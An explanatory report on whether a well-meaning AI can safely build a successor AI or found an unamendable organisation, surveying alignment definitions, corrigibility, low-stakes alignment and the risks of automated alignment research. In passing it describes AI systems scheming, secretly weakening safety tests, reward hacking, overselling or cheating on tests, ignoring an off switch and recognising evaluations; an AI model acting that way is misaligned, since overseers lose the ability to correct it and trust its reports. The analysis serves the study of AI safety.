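# Can an aligned AI safely handle dangerous tasks, such as building another AI or founding an organisation that cannot be changed?

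## What does it mean to call an AI aligned?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Researchers have used the term since at least 2015 but have not agreed on one meaning. Some use it to describe what an AI is trying to do, and others to describe the results of running it. The difference usually matters little, because when an AI with good intentions makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong train, the harm is usually small.

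In some tasks, an honest mistake can do great and lasting damage. Whether it is enough for an AI doing such a task to be aligned depends first of all on what "aligned" means. Building another AI is a realistic example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading proposal in which AI research agents would help make each new generation of AI safe, and people would hand over more of the research as the agents improve. Founding an organisation whose purpose nobody can later change is another example, since a badly drafted purpose could not be corrected.

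### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, gives a deliberately narrow definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants.

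The definition concerns the assistant's motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. An assistant who knew everything there is to know about H would make fewer mistakes about H's wishes. That would be a better assistant, Christiano writes, but not a more aligned one. (At very low levels of ability the idea loses its grip. If the assistant cannot even recognise H or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned.)

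Christiano says explicitly that an aligned assistant can get things wrong, and he lists four ways. The examples here are mine and only illustrate the type of error.

The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at that moment. For example, if H says "clear my Friday" and means only the afternoon, the assistant may also cancel a breakfast H was looking forward to. It may miss a side effect because it knows too little about the world, as when it moves H's files to a cheaper host that is about to close. It may foresee a side effect but not know that H would mind, as when it books a cheap flight at five in the morning and H hates early starts. It may also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

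Christiano's list of mistakes that an aligned AI could make includes one of the two dangerous tasks, since the AI could build an unaligned AI by accident. After cancelling a breakfast by mistake, an assistant will still try to put things right. But a botched AI is a new agent with aims of its own, and its builder's good intentions do not automatically carry over to it.

Christiano adds that he means the definition *de dicto* rather than *de re*, Latin terms philosophers use for two readings of a sentence about someone's aims. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On the de re reading, A is not trying to do what H wants, because H in fact wants oranges and A is not trying to get them. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do what H wants, because A aims to bring home whatever H wants and wrongly believes this to be apples. Christiano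 therefore counts A as aligned.

An AI can also be aligned de re but not de dicto. Suppose training left an AI with a fixed habit of buying oranges. Oranges are what H wants, so the AI is aligned de re, but it would keep buying them after H had tired of them. An AI aligned de dicto would have a reason to find out whether H's wishes had changed, and would switch once it learned that they had. Christiano expects such an AI to decide whether to ask H by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It can also misjudge this and fail to ask when it should.

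An AI can make moral and psychological errors and still be aligned in Christiano's sense. An AI that helps H to divide an estate fairly may have a poor grasp of fairness, or may misread a grieving relative, and still be trying to do what H wants. Christiano doesn't count fixing such errors as part of alignment, except where it is part of getting the AI to try at all. He thinks a broader definition would be defensible, but that it would include many problems that are much less urgent and probably call for quite different techniques. His claim about techniques seems safer than his claim about urgency, which depends on the disputed assumption that good motives make catastrophic mistakes unlikely.

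Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise". Nobody can simply infer an AI's motives from the objective that its developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not go through life trying to maximise it. He finds "what H wants" even harder to make precise, and treats clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. The definition also sets no sharp limit on how wrong A can be about H's wishes and still be aligned. An AI that kept delivering apples through a month of complaints would be hard to describe as "trying" to do what H wants. Still, the definition works well enough for an AI that roughly understands what its operator wants and accepts correction.

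In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property. Filan asked why a misaligned AI would be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair, except that there might be ten such employees for every human. The bad employee has aims that conflict with the firm's, whereas the AI that bought apples is like a good employee who made a mistake.

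### Competence, corrigibility and scheming

Competence is the knowledge, judgement and skill that determine whether a well-meant attempt succeeds. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, and the line burns out, causing an outage. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, and reserve "misalignment" for cases in which an AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

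Their division is close to Christiano's but not identical. They interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to include an AI whose training led it to believe honestly that the developers are wrong and that some harmful action is good. They also count something as a mistake only if a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm. That description poorly fits an AI that works for months on a successor which then does harm of its own, so their expectation that mistakes are significantly less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm does not automatically apply to such a project.

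An AI is corrigible when it is disposed to let its operator correct, retrain or stop it, and to help the operator do so. In the usual example, the operator presses an off switch and the AI turns off without looking for a way round. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. In Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), a corrigible AI also helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in effective control of their resources.

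Operators generally want an AI to be corrigible, so an aligned AI usually will be. It could still fail by mistake. For example, an operator might press the off switch in the middle of a long job, and the AI, knowing how much she cared about the job yesterday, might conclude that her hand slipped and carry on for her sake. Christiano expects capable AIs to avoid this particular mistake, because they don't need a very accurate model of a person to predict that she wants the machine off when she presses "off".

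An AI is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. For example, a research AI might secretly weaken the tests meant to catch it. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, use the word in this sense, and note that others reserve it for AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming isn't necessarily aligned. By their definition, it may still engage in isolated reward hacking, gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. Their main argument is that research agents with no intention of sabotage could still, by mistake, produce compelling and catastrophically misleading assessments of the next AI's safety.

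### Alignment as a good outcome

Before Christiano wrote his post, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the term a much wider meaning. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) used it for the whole research topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He treated both "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate.

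Yudkowsky compares the task to pointing a rocket in a particular direction once somebody has built it. He also observes that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. Similarly, he thinks the work on AI doesn't divide into building an advanced AI and then somehow making it produce good outcomes. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with a narrower term, the "value alignment problem", for matching an AI's preferences to human ones. Christiano once used "the alignment problem" in roughly Russell's sense, so some confusion over the word is understandable.

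There is a good case for the wide definition. People ultimately care about outcomes, and a field that produced kind-hearted AIs and a ruined world would have failed. The wide definition also includes some problems, such as helping people understand their own values, that researchers may neglect if they are classed as "competence", as they are under the narrow definition.

The wide definition makes it hard to tell alignment from other abilities. More accurate weather forecasts lead to better outcomes, so work on forecasting would count as work on alignment. Alignment could also depend on luck. Suppose that two copies of the power-grid AI run two grids, and one city loses power because only its grid has a worn line. If the outcome decides which individual systems are aligned, one copy is aligned and the other is not, though they are the same program. Yudkowsky's shorter formula, that the problem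 is to create AI systems such that "running them is a good idea", softens this objection, because people can judge beforehand whether something is a good idea.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what it would take to solve that problem, and leaves aside what makes a particular AI aligned. He starts from two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power in ways their users and designers never intended become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is access to the main benefits that superintelligent AI could bring, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. People solve the problem if they achieve both goals while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to draw out those agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

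Unlike Christiano's account, Carlsmith's leaves the AI's motives open, deliberately departing from some standard usage. Restrictions on what an AI can do may contribute to safety alongside its motives. Carlsmith does not require "complete alignment", meaning AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. He also does not require safety to be permanent, so people could solve the problem in his sense and lose control later.

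### One failure, several descriptions

Suppose an operator asks an AI to build a more capable successor. The AI does its honest best, tests the successor as carefully as it knows how, and reports that the successor is safe. The report is wrong, and the successor does enormous harm.

By Christiano's definition, the first AI was aligned but lacked the competence for the job. This definition leaves open whether aligned AIs can safely handle such tasks, and the answer may vary with the AI and the task. By an outcome definition, the first AI was never aligned, because running it led to a catastrophe. An aligned AI can then handle any task safely, because an AI that fails badly does not count as aligned. That answer is of little use to the operator, who would need to know how the task will end before she could call the AI aligned.

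For Carlsmith, people have failed on Safety if the successor AI helps cause a loss of control, whatever the first AI intended. He counts help with designing the next generation of AI and making it safe among the most important benefits AI could provide. This help includes an AI telling people that it cannot ensure the next generation will be safe. He therefore asks whether people can get this help without losing control.

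Suppose an AI founds an organisation at its operator's request, with a mission that nobody can change, and the mission turns out to be bad. Christiano would call the AI aligned but mistaken, while under a definition based on outcomes it would be unaligned. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AIs as a loss of control. If no AI went rogue, the result could be very bad without being an alignment failure in his sense.

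From here on, this report uses "aligned" in Christiano's sense, read de dicto, to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, regardless of how much it knows or how well it succeeds. An AI that schemes against its operator is therefore misaligned, so the remaining danger to examine is that an aligned AI may lack the competence for the task.

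## Why do some tasks stay dangerous for an AI that means well?

The harm an honest mistake does depends on the task as well as the agent. Suppose an aligned AI writes a payroll program and gets the overtime rule wrong. At the end of the month some employees notice they were underpaid, the AI fixes the program, and the firm pays what it owes. Now suppose the same AI, with the same skill and good intentions, drafts a charter that nobody can ever amend. If it makes a mistake of the same size in one clause, the organisation will follow that clause for as long as it exists.

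Suppose, for illustration, that a well-meaning AI makes a mistake in 1% of its tasks. If it does 1,000 tasks in which each mistake causes 1 unit of harm, including the work of fixing it, it will make ten mistakes on average and cause 10 units of harm. If it then does one task in which a mistake would cause 1,000,000 units of harm and nobody could fix it, the average harm is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units. That is a thousand times as much, although the AI is as careful and well-meaning as before.

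The operator also learns much less from the single large task. Over 1,000 small tasks she will almost always see between 2 and 20 mistakes, so she can estimate roughly how reliable the AI is. On the large task she has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing a million units. The AI's error rate would have to be 1 in 100,000 to bring the average loss back down to 10 units. She would need about 300,000 trials without a mistake, all on tasks just like the real one, to be 95% confident of such a rate from trials alone.

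### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano describes the safer kind of situation in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the AI starts to behave badly, its developers can retrain it before anything irreversible happens. This condition is demanding because it requires, among other things, that the world's AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people.

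Christiano also gives a formal version. An AI makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the outcome, assuming that the AI is aligned in all its later decisions. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the AI on the results of an earlier one. The goal is for the AI's total to fall short of an aligned AI's total by no more than a constant multiple of

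ρ × k × √T.

If ρ = 1 and k = 10, and we ignore the constant, the permitted shortfall over 10,000 decisions is 1,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 1,000,000 decisions it is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision. The AI keeps making mistakes, but it learns from them, so the average loss per decision falls. For a single decision with ρ = 1,000,000 and the same k, the permitted shortfall is 10,000,000 units. That is more than the largest loss the decision could cause, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Christiano says the guarantee is meaningful only when ρk, the damage that AI systems can do before anyone retrains them, is small compared with everything at stake.

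Christiano argues for the formula by adding up, over every decision, the gap between what an aligned AI would have done and what this one did. Gradient descent, the usual way of training an AI by many small adjustments, provably keeps such a sum within a multiple of √T when the training problem is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one bottom). Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano has no proof for the AIs that people actually build, but he gives informal reasons to expect a similar result. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the training signal scores each decision correctly, which he admits nobody can fully achieve.

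The low-stakes assumption is about the AI's surroundings, not its motives. Rohin Shah, later first author on the Google DeepMind paper on mistakes and misalignment, considered this separation the main attraction of Christiano's approach. It also means that the same AI can be safe in one job and dangerous in another.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define a high-stakes setting as one where catastrophically bad outcomes are possible and the worst case matters more than the average. They propose adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. They test this on a model that continues stories. The method looks for mistakes in advance, but it can only remove the kinds of failure that the search uncovers. It is much harder to show a new AI a realistic opportunity to take control of a country than to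 show a story-writing model a realistic story.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AIs could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what each piece was for, because retraining helps only if somebody can tell that a decision was bad.

### What turns a mistake into a disaster

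The most obvious sign of danger is that nobody could undo a mistake. If a payroll program underpays staff, the firm can fix it and pay the missing wages. An operator can delete a successor AI while she holds the only copy, but she may not be able to once it has spread to other people's computers, and deleting it will not reverse the harm it has already done. The problem starts earlier with an organisation that cannot be changed, because its founders intend its mission to be irreversible from the day they sign.

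Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, doubts that an AI can recognise an irreversible action before it knows what its operator values. In his example, a negative utilitarian, someone who cares only about reducing suffering, might think he should spend all his money on preventing space colonisation. Spending it on anything else would then be an irreversible mistake for him. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that an AI could measure its impact without knowing the operator's values, by checking how much an action changes its ability to achieve other goals, even randomly chosen ones. Turner's experiments were unpublished at the time. But Dai's puzzle matters most for borderline actions, and almost any sensible measure would class creating a powerful new agent or an unchangeable institution as high-impact.

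A mistake is also worse if its product goes on acting by itself and may resist correction. A faulty payroll program can be patched without resistance, but a successor AI with the wrong aims may have a reason to stop people from changing them, since the change would make those aims less likely to be achieved. An organisation has money, and its staff and lawyers may be legally required to defend the mission as written. One contributor to *rohinmshah's shortform*, a page of Rohin Shah's short posts and the replies to them, says that a few bad hires in a firm's personnel department will hire more people like themselves, so a single bad decision can grow. The same contributor counts it as a failure if a non-profit takes a worse direction after its founders retire. That is a good reason to want a fixed mission, but if the mission turns out to be bad, fixing it makes it harder to correct.

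Some tasks are also dangerous because nobody can try them out at full stakes. The firm can test its new payroll program by running it on last month's data and comparing the results with what it actually paid. Developers can test a successor only while they can still switch it off, but they most need to know how it will behave when they can't. A founder could run a pilot organisation for five years under a charter that she can still amend. She would learn something about its daily work but very little about how the charter will suit the world in fifty years, when nobody can amend it.

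Some tasks stay dangerous because mistakes in them can go unnoticed. Employees check their wages, so a payroll error soon comes to light, but an AI that its builder has trained badly may still give excellent answers to every question its evaluators think to ask. Dai and Christiano discuss a more exotic case, which they call "mindcrime", where an AI runs simulations so detailed that the simulated people can suffer, and does not realise that its operator would object. People outside the simulations are not hurt, so they have no reason to complain.

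Dai also worries that a well-meaning AI could damage the values by which people would judge its work. It might give people more power than their moral development can keep up with, or offer them pleasures they can't resist. It might sincerely argue for a moral view that is wrong but extremely persuasive. People might then approve of the result, but their approval would no longer be good evidence that the AI had served them well. An organisation that cannot be changed has a simpler version of this problem, because it can report steady success at a mission that would have horrified its founder.

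Finally, time may be short. Christiano imagines an AI that negotiates with a competitor's AI about how to combine their aims. It rightly doubts that it understands such deals well, but it fears losing to the competition, so it makes a binding agreement that people later recognise as a bad one. A developer racing a rival to build the next AI faces similar pressure. Someone founding an organisation is usually under less time pressure, and can spend another year on the draft unless she is dying or a legal opportunity is about to close.

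These properties come in degrees, and neither task always has all of them. Building another AI is most worrying when the new AI is capable, hard to recall and hard to check. An AI that trains a spam filter is also building another AI, but its operator can test the filter on old mail and discard it if it works badly. Similarly, an organisation whose board can change its purpose by a simple vote is much less dangerous than one with a permanent mission.

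### Building in a guess

Both tasks can also go wrong in the same way, which Christiano's apples example helps explain. This is an inference from his definition, not a claim he makes.

As long as A does H's shopping itself, its mistaken belief that she likes apples does little harm, because A will switch to oranges when she complains. Now suppose that H asks A to set up a permanent organisation to do her shopping. The charter has to state a purpose, so A writes down its best description, "supply H with apples". Or A might train a successor to do the shopping and reward it for every apple it delivers. Either way, A passes on its current belief about what H wants but not its aim of finding out. When H complains, A will understand that it was wrong, but the organisation or successor will be doing the shopping by then.

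This can happen even if A is not overconfident. Suppose A is 90% sure about the apples, and 90% is the right degree of confidence. If A does the shopping itself and H can complain after a week, there is a 10% chance of one bad week, or 0.1 bad weeks on average. If A fixes the choice for fifty years, there is a 10% chance of 2,600 bad weeks, or 260 on average.

An AI may sincerely try to give its successor the aim of doing what H wants, but instead give it the AI's current guess about what she wants. A currently believes that H wants apples, and apples are much easier to specify because A can count them. To reward a successor for doing what H wants, someone has to judge whether each delivery was what she wanted. If A is the judge, it will approve of the apples because it is relying on the same guess.

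A could write "whatever H wants" into the charter. That would avoid the mistake about fruit, but the charter would still have to specify who decides what H wants, how they find out, and what happens when she dies. A mistake in any of those clauses would be just as permanent. Christiano mentions a similar difficulty in his exchange with Dai. Suppose someone defines her long-term values indirectly and builds an AI that effectively optimises for them. Christiano would call this AI aligned but not corrigible, since it would probably take power from her in the short term to expand faster and keep her safer. If her definition were slightly wrong, she might be unable to correct it.

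### Can a well-intentioned plan be catastrophic?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, objected in a review of Christiano's post defining alignment that an AI with good intentions could still carry out sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user. A capable AI that is wrong about one important thing may act on its error with great skill, and so do more damage than a clumsy error usually does.

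In Kosoy's example, an AI called Alpha means well but has a flawed way of forming beliefs. It comes to believe that it is living in a simulation run by Beta, a malicious superintelligence. If that were true, the user would approve of some irreversible action, so Alpha takes that action in the real world.

Rohin Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be "quite surprising", especially if developers were specifically training the AI to be corrigible. He argued that if Alpha could predict that the user would say no, then Alpha was not corrigible, and it would be hard to call it aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because it is thinking about the simulated user, who would say yes. She also pointed out that Shah had added corrigibility as an extra condition, which amounts to conceding that good intentions are not enough.

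I think Kosoy is right about this. Her example shows that an AI can be aligned in Christiano's sense and still cause a catastrophe, but not that this is likely, and Shah was justified in asking for an argument that it was. He considered it more likely that an AI would pursue something other than what people want, so he thought researchers should work on motives first.

He illustrated this priority with a puzzle. Someone will toss a fair coin 21 times, and you must say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can easily build a machine that misreports each toss 1% of the time, or you can try to build a perfect machine, with a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The imperfect machine is the better plan. By my calculation, it gives you the wrong answer about 3% of the time, while trying to build the perfect one gives you the wrong answer 25% of the time, assuming you guess if you don't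 finish it.

Shah did not intend the puzzle as a full model of alignment. The imperfect machine does so well in it because a single misreported toss rarely changes the majority. If one misreported toss were a disaster, the chance of disaster over 21 tosses would be 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. The imperfect machine would still be the better of the two plans, so Shah's advice to researchers still holds. But a 19% chance of disaster would be a very good reason not to use the machine if you could avoid it. Working on motives first may be the right research strategy, but it may still be wrong to give the resulting AI a task in which every decision has to be right.

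Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about how to become confident that such an AI is safe. Kosoy argued that people can't rely on trial and error when the stakes are high, as when engineers send a spacecraft to Mars, so they need a theory that tells them what they can safely conclude from smaller experiments. Shah doubted that theory could provide a guarantee, because an engineer who has never seen a bridge collapse from resonance might prove a bridge safe in a model that leaves resonance out. Kosoy answered that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, even if the engineer never thought of it. Her reply is reasonable for bridges, but nobody has comparable equations for what an operator wants.

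In an exchange with Christiano, Dai asked whether an AI that failed to see anything wrong with mindcrime would violate alignment. Dai thought some errors must be so severe that Christiano would no longer describe the AI as "trying", but he did not know which ones, and Christiano could not give him a precise boundary. Christiano later answered that overlooking mindcrime would be a moral error and not a violation of alignment. He also conceded that an AI could technically kill everyone, even secretly, while trying to do what its operator wants, and that any sensible definition of alignment would probably have to allow this. The vague boundary is a problem for anyone who has to certify an AI as aligned, but neither of them denied that a clearly aligned AI could make a terrible mistake.

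Shah's reassurance is strongest when the operator can still step in. A corrigible AI that has misunderstood her will stop when she tells it to, and most misunderstandings will come to light before they do much harm. Shah named an exception when he first defended Christiano's definition, which is that a well-meaning AI might build an unaligned successor. The same reasoning applies to a permanent charter. Even if the AI that wrote it is willing to accept correction, the operator can't change the charter when she discovers the mistake.

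## How can an aligned AI end up building a misaligned one?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a well-meaning AI could build an unaligned successor even if it is diligent and diligent people check its work.

### From one agent to the next

Bowkis and colleagues number AI agents in order of increasing capability. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1. They try training methods, run tests and study what happens inside the new agent. The project ends with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe to use. In the paper, "safe" means that the agent is not scheming. If the assessment is favourable enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then joins the team working on Agent N+2.

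People first check an initial agent, Agent 0, for scheming. Each agent then has to assess only a successor slightly more capable than itself, in the hope that a chain of small steps can reach superintelligence. But the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the chain. If, for illustration, each assessment had an independent 2% chance of clearing a misaligned agent, the chance of at least one such error over twenty generations would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

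The chain could also break without Agent N+1 scheming, if people can't judge its research on Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want the assessment to also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the possibility that the research looks compelling but contains errors nobody has noticed, so the developers deploy a misaligned agent believing they have aligned it. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could turn out to be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align Agent N+1, in which case the researchers would know they had failed and could hold the agent back.

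The argument's only assumption about Agent N is that it isn't scheming, so it might still oversell unfinished work or cheat on a test, as current models sometimes do. An aligned agent would not want to mislead its operator in these ways, which removes part of the problem. But it could still make honest mistakes, and most of the argument relies only on those.

### Research that is hard to mark

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such test, and competent judges may disagree about the result.

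Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can teach an AI to do it. By contrast, most nineteenth-century physicists accepted without evidence that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. If they had trained a research assistant on their approval, it would have learned to defend the aether.

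Developers who wrongly believe that a powerful AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. Physicists, by contrast, could be wrong about the aether for decades without serious harm, before giving it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note to colleagues on the institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients. Developers who want a more productive AI can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback by putting the AI to work and seeing whether profits rise. An equally direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligence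 and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

Researchers therefore measure proxies, things they can observe safely and hope are related to alignment. They ask the agent questions to which they know the answers and count its lies. They use probes to look for signs of deception in the agent's internal activity. They also build model organisms, AIs that they deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it. Somebody then has to decide what the results imply about the agent's behaviour outside the tests. An agent that told no lies in 1,000 answers that its examiners could check might still lie about matters they can't check.

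An assessment can go wrong because a single study is wrong, for example if Agent N takes those 1,000 honest answers as proof of honesty in general. It can also go wrong if every study's findings are correct but the assessors combine them badly.

Agents would have to make these judgements even if they were given only well-defined tasks. In the early stages, people would set the research goals and assemble the assessment, while agents wrote code and searched for bad behaviour. But an agent searching for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, what situation to set up and how to interpret what it sees. Later, agents would invent new measures and research programmes and draft the assessments themselves, and people would read their reports much as a funding body reads reports from its grant holders.

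### Why people may miss an AI's mistakes

Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons mistakes may be harder to catch in research done by AI.

Training on human approval mainly removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent starts out making 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and training removes 90 of the obvious errors but only 10 of the subtle ones. Its research now has half as many errors, but 90 of the remaining 100 are subtle. A reviewer who finds few mistakes may then become overconfident in the work. Even an agent with good intentions can make these errors, because it may sincerely believe a bad inference is sound if people rewarded it for that inference throughout training.

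Agents may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", so the agent taking the test can see what it is for. This error would be easy to fix once noticed. But models can sometimes work out who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent might recognise a test in ways that a human reviewer would never think to check.

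Copies of one agent have the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the agent behaves) and learned from the same data, so they are likely to make the same errors more often than separate human researchers would. The agents also work fast, so they produce more research. That means more errors in total and more hidden connections between parts of the research, and it puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Finally, an argument that a superintelligence is safe may depend on concepts that people can't follow, and then they can't find its mistakes.

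A flawed measure could do more damage than a flawed result. If an agent invents a poor measure of honesty and other agents spend a year improving their scores on it, the flaw affects all of their research.

These are reasons to expect trouble, not measurements of it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that AI-made research could contain more errors than human research after people have reviewed both. An aligned agent would help its reviewers by volunteering its doubts and pointing out the weakest step in an argument, but it can't point out weaknesses it doesn't notice.

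### Ten passed tests

Assessors can combine sound results badly. Suppose developers initially think Agent N+1 is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. They run ten tests, each of which an aligned agent always passes and a misaligned one passes half the time. Agent N+1 passes all ten.

If the tests are independent, a misaligned agent had a chance of only (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of doing this. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the agent is misaligned is now

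(1/1,024) ÷ (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption, for example that agents behave in tests as they do in real use. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, a misaligned agent passes everything. The chance that a misaligned agent passes all ten tests is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024), or about 0.101. The chance that Agent N+1 is misaligned is

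0.101 ÷ (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%.

That is more than ninety times the earlier figure, although no test result has changed. Each study may be correct and may even mention the assumption. The assessors go wrong by treating the ten studies as independent evidence.

More tests of the same kind hardly help:

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Chance of misalignment after ten passes | After twenty passes |
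|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

One extra test that doesn't depend on the assumption would do much better. If a misaligned agent again passed half the time, the test would lower the 9.2% to 4.8%.

Trusting every AI-made study less is not enough to account for hidden problems when agents can produce many studies. Suppose reviewers assume that a misaligned agent passes each test 80% of the time instead of 50%, but still treat the tests as independent. After ten passes, they would put the chance of misalignment at about 10%, which is close to the right answer. After forty passes, they would put it at about 0.01%, while the right answer would still be about 9%.

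*Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on estimating the risk of unlikely disasters, argues more generally that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming that its main argument is correct. If the assessment puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed may matter far more than that figure.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave the way they do. An assessor who knew about this shared assumption could allow for it, as in the calculation above. But perhaps nobody has noticed it, and comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal every connection. Suppose you toss two fair coins and ask whether the first landed heads, whether the second did, and whether they match. Any two of these answers are independent, but together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly.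 If several papers rely on the assumption that agents can't manipulate their own training, their conclusions will all fail together once an agent learns how to do it.

The assessors could rely on a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to get wrong. But they would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose the papers. If that was Agent N, they would have to judge whether it chose well, which is also hard.

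The same problem affects the techniques for aligning Agent N+1. Developers often use several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail in the same conditions.

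Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability. They concluded that three techniques that take few resources to apply to current models share almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger AI. Two others, debate and representation engineering, mostly have different weaknesses from each other. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering changes how an AI internally represents concepts such as honesty. But six of the seven techniques, including these two, could fail if an AI generalised from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

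Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning rather than experiment, and call their analysis exploratory. Their text and summary table seem to disagree about whether one technique is open to deception. Their individual verdicts may well change, but a developer who counts safeguards without asking when each would fail is still making the same mistake as the assessor with ten tests.

### Do different AIs make different mistakes?

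An operator who worries that copies of Agent N share its blind spots could ask AIs from other companies to check its work. Several groups have used questions with known answers to measure how independent such checks are.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two different prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 is what independent judges would show and 1 means that they err on exactly the same questions. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

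n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. The ten judges were therefore worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5.

More accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Two earlier papers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

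In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to shared errors.

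Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same task is 5.8, which seems to support the claim that AI errors coincide more than human ones, although the comparison favours the humans. Kohli treated the answer most of 100 people chose as correct, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

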